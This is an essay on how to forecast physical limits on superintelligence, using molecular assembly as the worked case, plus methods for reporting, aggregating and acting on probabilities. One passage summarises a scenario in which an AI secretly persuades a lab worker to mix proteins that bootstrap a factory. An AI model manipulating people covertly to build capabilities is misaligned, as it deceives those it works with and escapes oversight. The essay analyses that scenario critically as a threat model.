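Smalley reasoned that the strength of a chemical bond depends on all the nearby atoms, so a robot inserting an atom would have to control the neighbouring atoms too, with a separate arm for each. Because the arms would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too thick to fit in the reaction space, which is about a nanometre wide (the "fat fingers" problem). The atom would also stick to the arm carrying it, so the robot often couldn't release it in the right place (the "sticky fingers" problem).

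Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, bring reactive molecules together without gripping every atom, because each molecule's own bonds hold it together. They are a good counterexample to the claim that precise chemistry needs one finger per atom.

Smalley accepted the point about enzymes and changed his objection. He wrote that enzymes work only in water, so they can't make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel, and that a machine without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that groups of atoms on the tool could do the work that water and enzymes do in a cell. In his last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a "very,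 very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Smalley was wrong that enzymes need liquid water around them, since Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov had shown in 1984 that some work in almost dry organic solvents. He also gave no reason why the list of reactions must be short. Drexler referred him to the calculations in *Nanosystems* but could not cite experiments showing that the list was long. Each then treated the other's failure to answer as a concession. Drexler suggested that Smalley attacked a straw man because nobody had found a valid criticism, and Smalley concluded that Drexler implicitly agreed with him because he had supplied no working strategy.

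Smalley never withdrew his conclusion, and his last letter still said that such an assembler could not be built, but his reasons had changed. He first cited two problems that he called fundamental. He later argued that precise chemistry needs something like an enzyme in a liquid, and that few reactions would work reliably without one. The later argument is weaker support for calling the assembler impossible, because it depends on how many suitable reactions exist, which experiments could test.

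### Jones's objections and the replies

Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, raised more specific problems on his blog, Soft Machines. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he wrote that *Nanosystems* has no obvious errors and that its proposals break no obvious physical law, but that many components are "black boxes" whose insides nobody has designed. *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* turns his doubts into research questions.

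**Surfaces.** Designers used software that treats a part as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is bent too far. But real surfaces often rearrange, and some very small diamonds form a graphite coating. A reply in *the hard limits of hard nanotech* gives the counterexample of adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice with hydrogen on its surface, which survives melting at 270 °C. However, adamantane is compact and unstrained, while many of the proposed gears and bearings are neither.

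**Thermal motion.** Heat makes every part vibrate. If a spring of stiffness K holds a tool in place, its typical displacement in any one direction is

σ = √(kT / K)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature and a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is 0.02 nanometres. The tool would then be off by a full carbon–carbon bond length, about 0.15 nanometres, roughly twice in 10¹³ tries. At a quarter of that stiffness, σ doubles and the error rate rises to about one in 4,400. This is why *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* pays so much attention to stiffness. Jones accepts Drexler's calculation that the tip of an arm could stay within an atom's width of its target. He doubts that this is enough, because the arm's supports would shake as well.

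Small machines have a lot of surface for their volume, so friction affects them more. Jones found that where he could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. Friction also produces heat, which makes surfaces more likely to rearrange. Some experimental evidence supports Drexler. In 2000 John Cumings and Alex Zettl slid one carbon nanotube in and out of another and found very little friction and no visible wear.

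**Power and supplies.** Drexler's motor passes electric charge across tiny gaps, and the current depends so strongly on the width of each gap that a little shaking could ruin it. The factory must also take in raw materials while keeping out water and oxygen, which would damage its tools. Pumps in living cells select molecules, but far from perfectly. Readers of Jones's blog suggested purifying the supply beforehand with ordinary equipment, or accepting a very low rate of contamination.

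Drexler would begin with soft machines that work in water, like those in cells, and use them to build hard ones that work in a vacuum. Jones cannot see how to get from soft machines to hard ones. In an interview with Open Philanthropy (2014), he was more optimistic about the soft ones. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle would start instead with scanning probe microscopes, which detect or move atoms with a very sharp tip.

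Drexler's supporters accept much of this. Their list, *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, begins by saying that a great many challenges remain. Jones said that if he had to referee a $50 million proposal to develop the technology, he would reject it but recommend $2 million for preliminary studies, so he evidently did not think the idea was hopeless.

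### The review of 2006

The US Congress asked a National Research Council committee to examine whether manufacturers could make materials and devices by self-assembly, in which molecules drifting in a fluid join up by themselves. The committee also chose to consider the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision, and it reported on both in the National Academy of Sciences' *A Matter of Size* (2006). According to Open Philanthropy, the committee found no specific mistake in Drexler's calculations but did not consider them a reliable guide to what future factories could do. It concluded that nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such systems would eventually reach, and it recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

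The committee was more definite about self-assembly. Chemists already make materials and simple devices this way, but basic self-assembly can't correct mistakes. Suppose each join has a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong. An object with 100 joins would come out perfect about 90% of the time, and one with 10,000 joins about once in 22,000 attempts. Complex products therefore need some way to check parts or restrict their movement.

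Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, and said it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. Open Philanthropy notes that the society's report discussed the idea in only two pages and may have been criticising an older version of it. The five experts Open Philanthropy interviewed generally thought that some form of the technology was possible in principle. Their agreement is weak evidence, because the group was so small and included Drexler and another prominent supporter.

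### What experiments have shown

In 1989 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer used a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface. The atoms were weakly attached and stayed in place only because the metal was extremely cold. Later experiments came closer to what Drexler proposed.

- In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used a microscope tip to carry out every step of a simple chemical reaction, including joining two molecules.
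- In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues removed single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back by mechanical contact alone. In 2008 the same research group swapped tin and silicon atoms at room temperature to write "Si".
- In 2004 Australian physicists placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon. They first used a tip to remove individual hydrogen atoms from a protective layer, a method that Joseph Lyding's group had developed in the 1990s.
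- In 2025 researchers at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reversed the usual arrangement. They fixed specially made molecules to a silicon surface and used them to pull hydrogen atoms off the microscope's tip. Removing hydrogen in this way is one of the basic steps in proposals for building diamond.

DNA offers another route, because its strands pair according to their sequence. In 2006 Paul Rothemund introduced DNA origami, in which short strands fold a long one into almost any flat shape. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group built an assembly line in which a DNA "walker" passed three stations and could collect a gold particle at each, which allowed eight different products. In 2017 the group reported DNA tiles that made copies of a two-tile pattern, though the researchers had to supply the finished tiles.

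In 2013, David Leigh's group built a small synthetic machine that travels along a molecular thread and joins three amino acids in the order it meets them. It took about 12 hours to make each bond, while a ribosome makes 15 to 20 a second.

These experiments are strong evidence that people can control individual bonds. They are much weaker evidence that a molecular factory could work, because none of them involved the long, automatic sequence of different reactions needed to make a diamond gear. Open Philanthropy found no focused research programme for atomically precise manufacturing, so few people have tried, and the scarcity of results is only weak evidence against such a factory.

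### What cells prove

Cells already meet some descriptions of a molecular assembler. A ribosome joins amino acids in the order its instructions specify, and a bacterium can build a copy of itself from sugar and salts in under an hour. This proves that molecular machines can follow a program, work despite thermal motion and reproduce. They can also be more accurate than Drexler's simplest machine would need to be. A ribosome inserts a wrong amino acid perhaps once in several thousand, but cells copy DNA with only about one error in a billion letters because they check and repair it.

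The molecular machines in cells are soft and depend on water and random motion, so they do not prove that stiff machines can work in a vacuum. Speakers at a 2005 debate in Nottingham, published by the physicist Philip Moriarty and others, agreed that biology proves some kind of advanced nanotechnology is possible and asked whether it supports Drexler's version. In *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones summarises Drexler's reply that evolution had poor materials and no foresight, so engineers should be able to do better. Jones suspects that softness is an advantage at this scale. A calcium pump, for example, works only because it can change shape.

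Cells also make a narrower range of materials than Drexler's factories would, though a wider one than Smalley suggested when he wrote of "meat and bone". Some bacteria grow magnetic crystals, and algae called diatoms build shells of silica. An agent that wanted a new drug or a weapon might not need any material beyond what cells can make. It could then use modified cells instead, and the feasibility of diamond machines would not matter.

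### A ladder of claims

"Molecular assembly is impossible" is too vague for a single probability. Drexler's critics and supporters could agree on much of the evidence and still assign it very different probabilities because they have different machines in mind. A forecaster can replace the statement with four claims, each of which includes the one before. To exclude living cells, all four concern machines that position reactive molecules mechanically and contain no biological parts.

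| Name | What some agent could build |
|---|---|
| One structure | A machine that makes one chosen covalent structure of at least 100 atoms, through an automatic sequence of positioned reactions |
| Many structures | A machine that does this for thousands of structures of at least 10,000 atoms, in several materials, when given new instructions |
| Self-copying | A machine that does all of this and also makes a working copy of itself from simple molecules |
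| Any structure | A machine that does all of this and can make every chemically stable structure up to a micrometre across |

Credence can never rise on the way down. If A is one claim and the next adds a further condition B, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

and P(B | A) is at most 1. The two credences are equal only if the forecaster is certain that anything that satisfied A would also satisfy B. The wording matters here. A machine that could make nothing except copies of itself would not count as "self-copying" in this table, because it could not make many structures. If it did count, the claims would no longer be nested and the rule would not apply.

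The last claim is by far the weakest, since a single stable structure that no machine could make would refute it. Some molecules may be impossible to build in steps because every half-built version collapses into something else, as an unfinished arch falls without support. Builders hold up an arch with scaffolding, but a machine might be unable to remove a scaffold from inside a closed cage of atoms. Genewein and colleagues likewise include among their limits on superintelligence that some logically possible arrangements of matter may be physically unreachable.

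The basic laws of motion also work in reverse, so in principle any way of taking a structure apart is also a way of assembling it. But reversing the burning of a diamond would require trillions of gas molecules to arrive at exactly the right places and speeds, which no machine could arrange.

Drexler does not defend the last claim. He told Open Philanthropy that his proposal does not include a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object. Arguments against such a machine, including some of Smalley's, should therefore barely change a forecaster's credence in the claim about many structures.

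### Designing without experiments

A superintelligence might design a factory much faster than people could, but its speed would depend on how much it could rely on calculation. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins. The proteins form a simple factory, which builds a better one. For this to happen quickly and in secret, almost every step would have to work on the first or second attempt.

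The laws that govern chemistry are well known, but solving their equations exactly is hopeless for all but the smallest systems. The state of N electrons depends on all their positions at once. On a grid with ten points in each direction, there are 10^(3N) combinations of positions, so describing the state of 28 electrons takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The work grows as the cube of the number of electrons in a standard fast method, and as the fourth power in a more accurate one. Suppose a small supercomputer needs one minute for 100 electrons with the fast method and 100 minutes with the accurate one.

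| Electrons | Fast method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Drexler's simplest assembler would have about 80 million outer electrons, so simulating all of it with the fast method would take about a trillion years. A computer a billion times faster would still take 1,000 years.

Even the more accurate approximations have errors. In 2006 Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues tested one on the band gap, which determines how a material conducts electricity, and its result for diamond was off by about 8%. For assembly, a reaction's energy barrier matters more. Reaction rates depend exponentially on this barrier, so an error of 0.2 electronvolts, which is common for fast methods, changes the predicted rate at room temperature by a factor of about 2,000.

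Such errors accumulate over a long design. As an invented example, suppose a factory depends on 20 predictions, each with a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 12%. If testing and correcting each part raises the 90% to 99%, that chance rises to 82%.

Those who expect a superintelligence to need few experiments can reasonably argue that a designer only has to find some molecules whose behaviour is easy to predict, not predict the behaviour of every molecule. Nanowerk's *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* recommends choosing stiff structures that standard methods can model with confidence, even if other designs would perform better. At room temperature, an unwanted reaction will be 10¹⁵ times slower than the intended one if its barrier is about 0.9 electronvolts higher. If a designer requires a calculated difference of 1.3 electronvolts,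 the true difference will still be at least 0.9 even if each calculated barrier is wrong by 0.2.

The designer also needs the computationally intensive calculation only for the few dozen atoms that react, and can model the rest of the machine as a set of springs. Machine-learning models can approximate the intensive methods with a tiny fraction of the computation, although they usually reproduce the errors in their training data. Quantum computers may eventually handle some of the hardest cases.

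Wide margins work well for a planned reaction but don't protect against something the designer left out, such as a contaminant or a surface that rearranges unexpectedly. The proteins in Yudkowsky's story are a particularly bad case because they are flexible and work in water. AI systems can predict the shapes of many proteins, but a factory also depends on how the proteins move and react with everything around them. A superintelligence would probably need far fewer experiments than people would, but designing a complete factory with none seems very unlikely.

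### Illustrative probabilities

The table gives invented credences for the four claims. The middle column assumes that the machine is possible and that a superintelligence has good laboratories, wants to build it and meets no opposition. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Claim | Possible | Built within ten years of superintelligence, if possible | Built within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
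| One structure | 95% | 85% | 81% |
| Many structures | 70% | 55% | 39% |
| Self-copying | 55% | 45% | 25% |
| Any structure | 3% | 10% | 0.3% |

The first claim gets 95% because experimenters have already done several of the necessary steps, and the main remaining task is to perform many of them in sequence. Making many structures gets 70% because of Smalley's worry about the list of reactions and Jones's about surfaces. A machine that could make thousands of structures could probably make most of its own parts, so the probability for self-copying is not much lower.

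The figures in the last column must also never increase from one row to the next, a rule that is easy to break by accident. If the forecaster raised the middle figure for self-copying from 45% to 80%, the product would be 44%. That would make a self-copying machine more likely within ten years than a machine that makes many structures, even though every self-copying machine also makes many structures.

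Except for the claim about any structure, these figures are far from 0 and 1. In the earlier example, the probability that faster-than-light signalling is possible was about 0.11%, because it would conflict with a law that physicists have tested extremely well. Molecular assembly conflicts with no such law, and part of it works in cells, but nobody has tested most of the machinery. Well-informed people could reasonably choose figures 20 or 30 points away from those in the table.

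New evidence also moves credences in the middle of the scale much further than credences near the ends. A result that is three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false would raise a credence of 70% in the claim to about 88%, but a credence of 0.11% to only about 0.33%.

Several experiments could have an effect of that size, though they would not all change the same column.

- **A long automatic sequence.** A probe could perform 1,000 positioned reactions of several kinds without human help while researchers counted the errors. Success would nearly settle the claim about one structure, and a low error rate would raise the credence in many structures.
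- **A strained part.** Chemists could make a small diamond-like bearing by any method and see whether it keeps its shape at room temperature. If several designs turned to graphite, the credence in many structures should fall, though less for materials other than diamond.
- **Friction under load.** Measuring how much heat such a bearing produces at high speed would show whether Jones or Drexler was closer. High friction would mostly rule out fast factories, since a slow one could still make the same objects.
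- **A blind test of simulation.** An AI could predict the results of 100 positioned reactions that nobody had tried, and experimenters could then carry them out. A score of 95 would be a good reason to raise the figures for "within ten years", but would hardly change what is possible.

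## Reporting the probabilities and acting on them

A credence of 55% that someone could build a self-copying molecular machine means little to a reader who doesn't know what counts as self-copying, what resources the builders have or where the figure came from. A written forecast should give the exact claim, separate probabilities for "possible" and "achieved", the weakest link in the argument, a range, and an observation that would change the figures.

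Words such as "unlikely" can't replace numerical probabilities. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012) warns that hindsight changes what such phrases seem to mean. Forecasters who wrote "fair chance" will probably remember meaning a low probability if the event didn't happen and a high one if it did.

### A complete example

The central figures below are the invented ones from the ladder of claims about molecular assembly.

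| Part of the forecast | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Some agent can build a machine, with no biological parts, that makes thousands of different structures of at least 10,000 atoms on instruction and also makes a working copy of itself from simple molecules |
| Conditions | A superintelligence has good laboratories, wants to build the machine and meets no opposition |
| Test of success | Two independent laboratories watch a copy make another copy |
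| Possible at all | 55% (range 25% to 80%) |
| Built within ten years of superintelligence, if possible | 45% (range 32% to 62%) |
| Built within ten years | 25% (range 8% to 50%) |
| Weakest link | Whether enough reactions work reliably when a machine positions the molecules |
| Observation that would change the figures | A serious attempt at 1,000 positioned reactions of several kinds in an automatic sequence. Success would raise "possible" to 75%, and failure would lower it to 40% |

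The matching limit claim, that no agent can build the machine, gets the remaining 45%. The ranges show how the result changes if the forecaster uses other inputs they would also find reasonable. Multiplying the two low figures gives 8%, and multiplying the two high ones gives 50%.

The credences in the last row can be checked for consistency. A forecaster's present credence must equal the average of the credences they expect to hold after the experiment, weighted by the chance of each result. A present credence of 55% is consistent with the other two only if the experiment has about a 43% chance of success, since 0.43 × 75% + 0.57 × 40% ≈ 55%. A forecaster who thinks success is 80% likely should already be at 68%.

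The observation should also be one that people on opposite sides expect to turn out differently. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group moved the other much. Avital Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, noted that the two groups often agreed about the near future but disagreed strongly about extinction by 2100, so the outcomes of the short-term questions could not show who was right about the long term. The institute has since worked on getting opponents to agree in advance which earlier events would change their minds. For molecular machines, Drexler and Jones might both expect a microscope to place another 50 atoms correctly, but they would disagree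 about the friction in a diamond bearing.

### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose three experts put the chance that a limit will fail at 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by three, or about 3.4%. To find the geometric mean of the odds, the forecaster converts each probability to odds, multiplies the three together and takes the cube root:

(0.1111 × 0.001001 × 0.00001)^(1/3) ≈ 0.00104

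This corresponds to a probability of about 0.10%, or one in 970. The two methods differ by a factor of 33.

The arithmetic mean is correct if the three experts rely on different theories, exactly one theory is right, and each is equally likely to be right. It misleads if the highest estimate is a careless guess, because that estimate alone keeps the mean above 3.3%, however low the other two are. If the third expert found new evidence and lowered their estimate from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, the mean would still be 3.4%.

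The geometric mean works well when experts have studied the same evidence and are as likely to put the odds ten times too high as ten times too low. It misleads when a very low figure comes from overconfidence. If the third expert changed their answer to one in a billion, the result would fall from one in 970 to about one in 21,000, even if the first expert had a good reason for saying 10%. A single answer of zero makes the result zero.

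Forecasters do sometimes give a probability of zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* counts 31 zeros among the tournament's forecasts on four extinction questions, 25 of them from superforecasters, and excludes them before combining the rest. This raises the combined forecast, so it would be better to ask those forecasters for a number above zero.

The geometric mean can also give inconsistent answers when a claim has several parts. Suppose one expert gives 10% to route A and 0.1% to route B, another gives the reverse, and at most one route can work. Both experts think there is a 10.1% chance that one of them works. Taking the geometric mean of their odds for each route separately gives about 1% for each, or 2.1% in total. A forecaster who uses this method should combine the experts' answers to the question that matters, not to its parts.

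Tournaments offer some evidence for the geometric method. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) lists weighted averaging of log-odds among the methods that work, and the geometric mean is the equal-weight version. But most tournament questions don't involve probabilities as small as one in 100,000.

For the Space Shuttle, the arithmetic mean of the risk estimates would have been more accurate than the geometric mean of the odds. Price (2023) recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of disaster, while engineers questioned by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100 launches. The arithmetic mean of these figures is one in 200, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about one in 3,100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers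 knew the machine better, and their estimate was closer than either average. A forecaster who combines estimates should also report the individual figures and try to find out why they differ.

### Very small probabilities and questions that may never resolve

People find it hard to give consistent answers about very small probabilities. According to Morris, they usually treat a tiny chance as zero, but greatly overestimate it when asked to think about it. Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger one.

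The way a question is asked can greatly change the answer. In a public survey connected with the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% in one version and one in 15 million in another. The second version asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. It is unclear how much each of these changes contributed to the difference.

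In a personal comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute thought this had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The employee also called the forecasting of low probabilities "very little studied".

In 2023 the institute planned to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where researchers know the true answer. It also considered asking whether a risk is larger or smaller than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. Comparisons may be easier than numbers, but judging by the survey, the choice of comparison could influence the answer. A forecaster can guard against this by answering once as a percentage and once as odds, several days apart, and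 reporting both answers if they differ.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to scoring forecasts of existential risk, because feedback arrives slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Many claims about the limits on a superintelligence have the same problem.

One alternative is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to this method or to ordinary scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is good evidence that the method makes people try hard, but weaker evidence that it would produce accurate forecasts on limit claims, because forecasters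 who share a mistaken assumption can predict one another perfectly.

A reviewer can sometimes score probabilities by waiting to see what happens. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation. For claims that nobody can settle, a reviewer can still check that the probabilities are consistent with one another.

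### How much confidence a decision needs

The same credence can be high enough for one decision and far too low for another. Suppose relying on a limit saves an amount K, but leads to a loss of L if the limit fails. With a credence of c in the limit, relying on it has the better expected result when (1 − c) × L is less than K, which means

c > 1 − K/L

In the example above, the forecaster has a 75% credence that nobody will build a self-copying machine within ten years of superintelligence. Two organisations might use this figure to weigh costs and benefits, which are invented here for illustration.

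- A foundation is ranking research projects. One costs $10 million and will be worth $30 million if someone builds the machine in that time, and nothing otherwise. The foundation should drop the project if its credence in the limit is above 1 − 10/30, or 67%. At 75%, it should drop it.
- A government could spend $2 billion on ways to detect and stop such machines. This would prevent $400 billion of damage if someone builds one. The government should rely on the limit only if its credence is above 1 − 2/400, or 99.5%. At 75%, it should spend the money.

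The forecaster's range for the chance of a machine runs from 8% to 50%. The foundation should fund the project if the chance is above 33%, which falls within that range, so further research on the probability could change its decision. The government's threshold is 0.5%, far below the whole range, so it can act without a better estimate.

Price argues that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He therefore places a heavier burden of proof on those who dismiss a catastrophic risk from AI than on those who warn of one. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

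Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a very crude upper bound on an acceptable risk of human extinction from AI. The comparison depends on what corresponds to a flight, which could be one AI model, one year or the whole development of superintelligence. It also leaves out the downsides of precautions. If a precaution could cause great harm, for example by delaying a cure for a deadly disease, K is large too and the required confidence falls.

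### Deciding without a probability

Some economists would refuse to give the 75% at all. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain why, using a US election poll from May 2024 as an example of missing data. In the poll, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. If nothing is known about those who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. A larger poll with the same response rate would not narrow this range. Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who don't respond resemble those who do, which Dominitz and Manski call "incredible certitude". They prefer weaker assumptions, such as a limit on how much the two groups differ, and accept a range instead of a single figure.

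On superintelligence, they ask whether AI will handle missing data better than people do. They doubt that current machine learning will, because the published research they found mostly fills gaps by making the same doubtful assumption, but they don't rule out a new approach. The mathematical part of their argument is very secure, since more data of the same kind can't reveal what is missing. Their doubt about AI is a judgement based on research published so far. An AI could also look for a different kind of data, such as official records, which they agree can help.

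A forecaster could borrow Dominitz and Manski's method, although they don't treat superintelligence itself as missing data. As an invented example, suppose a list contains 100 claimed limits. Capable people have seriously tried to break 20 of them, and 19 of those have held. If nothing is known about the other 80, between 19% and 99% of the list would hold against such an attempt. If the untested limits hold at a rate between 80% and 95%, the range narrows to 83–95%. The narrower range is only as credible as that assumption, and a superintelligence might try much harder than people have.

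Decision theorists have rules for choosing without probabilities. The maximin rule is to choose the action with the best worst case. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between an action's result and the best result available. A Bayesian instead chooses the action with the best expected result.

| Rule | Foundation's project | Government's measures |
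|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Drop it: the worst result is $0, against a loss of $10 million | Pay for them |
| Minimax regret | Fund it: the largest regret is $10 million, against $20 million | Pay for them |
| Bayesian, with a 25% chance of a machine | Drop it: the expected loss from funding is $2.5 million | Pay for them |

A Bayesian can object that declining to assign a probability can still lead to the same decision as assigning one. In a yes-or-no choice with two possible states of the world, minimax regret always picks the action that would be best if each state had a 50% chance. The foundation would therefore also fund a project with the same costs and rewards that paid off only if someone sent a signal faster than light. Dominitz and Manski could answer that a realistic list of possibilities should leave such a signal out, but leaving it out affects the decision in the same way as giving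 it a probability of zero.

They also have a good objection to the Bayesian. Someone with little evidence has no credible way to choose between 10% and 40%, and giving a precise figure hides this. A forecaster can meet both objections by applying minimax regret to a range of probabilities. With a range of 8% to 50%, funding the project could have an expected loss of up to $7.6 million, while dropping it could forgo an expected gain of up to $5 million, so the foundation should drop it.

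### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Multiplying probabilities by stakes gives strange results when the stakes have no upper limit. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside the known universe to kill a vast number of people. Suppose the stranger names 10³⁰ people and the victim gives the threat a one in 10²⁰ chance of being real. The expected number of deaths from refusing is ten billion, so the victim should apparently pay. If the victim lowers the probability, the stranger can name a larger number.

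Doubts about physics can lead to the same problem. If a failure of known physics would allow infinitely many happy lives, even a one-in-a-billion chance of such a failure seems to outweigh any finite benefit.

*What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) argues that any value people can affect is finite if current physics is roughly right. If the world economy grew 2% a year, it would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times larger in 100,000 years, but in that time nobody could travel much beyond the Milky Way. Even if all the galaxy's mass became people who each produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year, growth over that period would average only about 0.3% a year. Over longer periods, the reachable volume of space grows at most with the cube of time, so exponential growth must end.

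They extend the argument to things that people call infinitely valuable. If the reachable universe has room for at most M bananas, then a finite value, M + 1 bananas, is enough to rank a human life above any number of bananas that could exist.

Sandberg and Manheim accept that physicists might be wrong and that this leaves a very small chance of infinite value. They give two main reasons why that chance need not dominate every decision.

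First, common arguments for maximising expected value don't apply to uncertainty about the laws of physics. One argument is that gains and losses even out over many bets, but which laws are true is a single bet. Another relies on hedging the risk in a market, and nobody can hedge this one. This weakens the case for maximising expected value but doesn't show that it is wrong.

Their second reason is that some probabilities are too small to use. They imagine a man who gives up a guaranteed $1 for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion. Even if he later saw evidence that favoured a win by 10⁵⁰ to 1, he would still have to believe that he had lost. They argue that a rational person shouldn't choose a prize if no possible evidence could convince them that they had received it. However, their generous cut-off is roughly one in e^(10^123), where e is about 2.7, far below any probability a forecaster would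 write down. A one in 900 chance that faster-than-light signalling is possible easily passes the evidence test, because a few independent experiments could make it close to certain.

People who would ignore much larger probabilities, such as anything below one in a billion, can point out that nobody has shown that forecasters can estimate probabilities that small. Ignoring them also protects a decision-maker from anyone who invents large enough stakes. Someone who always bets on such small probabilities will almost certainly lose every bet.

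The first argument against ignoring small probabilities is that small risks add up. If society faces 10,000 independent hazards, each with a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1%. Ignoring every hazard with a probability below one in 100,000 would mean ignoring all of them. A defender of this threshold can group the hazards before applying it, but whether they are ignored then depends on how they are grouped. A fixed probability floor has the same problem.

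Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas raise a more general objection. Someone starts with a guaranteed prize and is repeatedly offered a trade that lowers the chance of winning by 1% of its current value and makes the prize 1,000 times larger. Each trade looks attractive, but after about 2,300 of them the chance of winning is one in ten billion. Anyone who prefers the original prize to that final gamble must either refuse one of the trades, however large its prize, or accept that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

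Price thinks that any practical answer to Pascal's mugging must rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. He adds that the problem doesn't arise for AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. This is a good answer when the evidence supports those probabilities, but it doesn't help with a one in a billion chance that physics allows infinite value.

For most decisions about limits, it is more useful to ask how much an action would change the probability. Paying the stranger might make the disaster less likely, but with no evidence about such powers, paying could just as easily make it more likely. Likewise, a small chance that physics allows unlimited value is a reason to fund a project only if there is evidence that the project would help obtain that value. A forecaster should also work out the decision with and without the smallest probabilities, and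 tell the reader if including them changes the decision.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can find many errors in a finished forecast without being an expert on the limit itself.

- **The claim is incomplete.** It doesn't name the resources, the deadline or the test of success.
- **"Possible" and "achieved" share one figure,** or "achieved" has the higher one.
- **The conclusion has the same credence as the law behind it.** The forecaster has probably not considered failed premises or substitute routes.
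- **A conjecture appears as a theorem.** Look for "provably" or "mathematically impossible", and check whether anyone has proved the result for the task and input size in question.
- **A narrower claim has a higher probability than a broader one that includes it.**
- **The probability is 0% or 100%, or many unrelated claims all have 1%.** The forecaster may be using a fixed floor.
- **An extreme figure, such as one in a million, rests on a single argument.**
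- **The same doubt lowers two figures,** or several obstacles that share an assumption are multiplied as if they were independent.
- **Only the combined expert figure appears.** The reader also needs the individual answers and the method of combining them.
- **No observation would change the forecast,** or both sides expect the same result from the one it names.
- **A safety decision relies on the limit without a comparison of costs.** Ask how much would be lost if the limit failed, and whether the credence is above the threshold that this loss implies.
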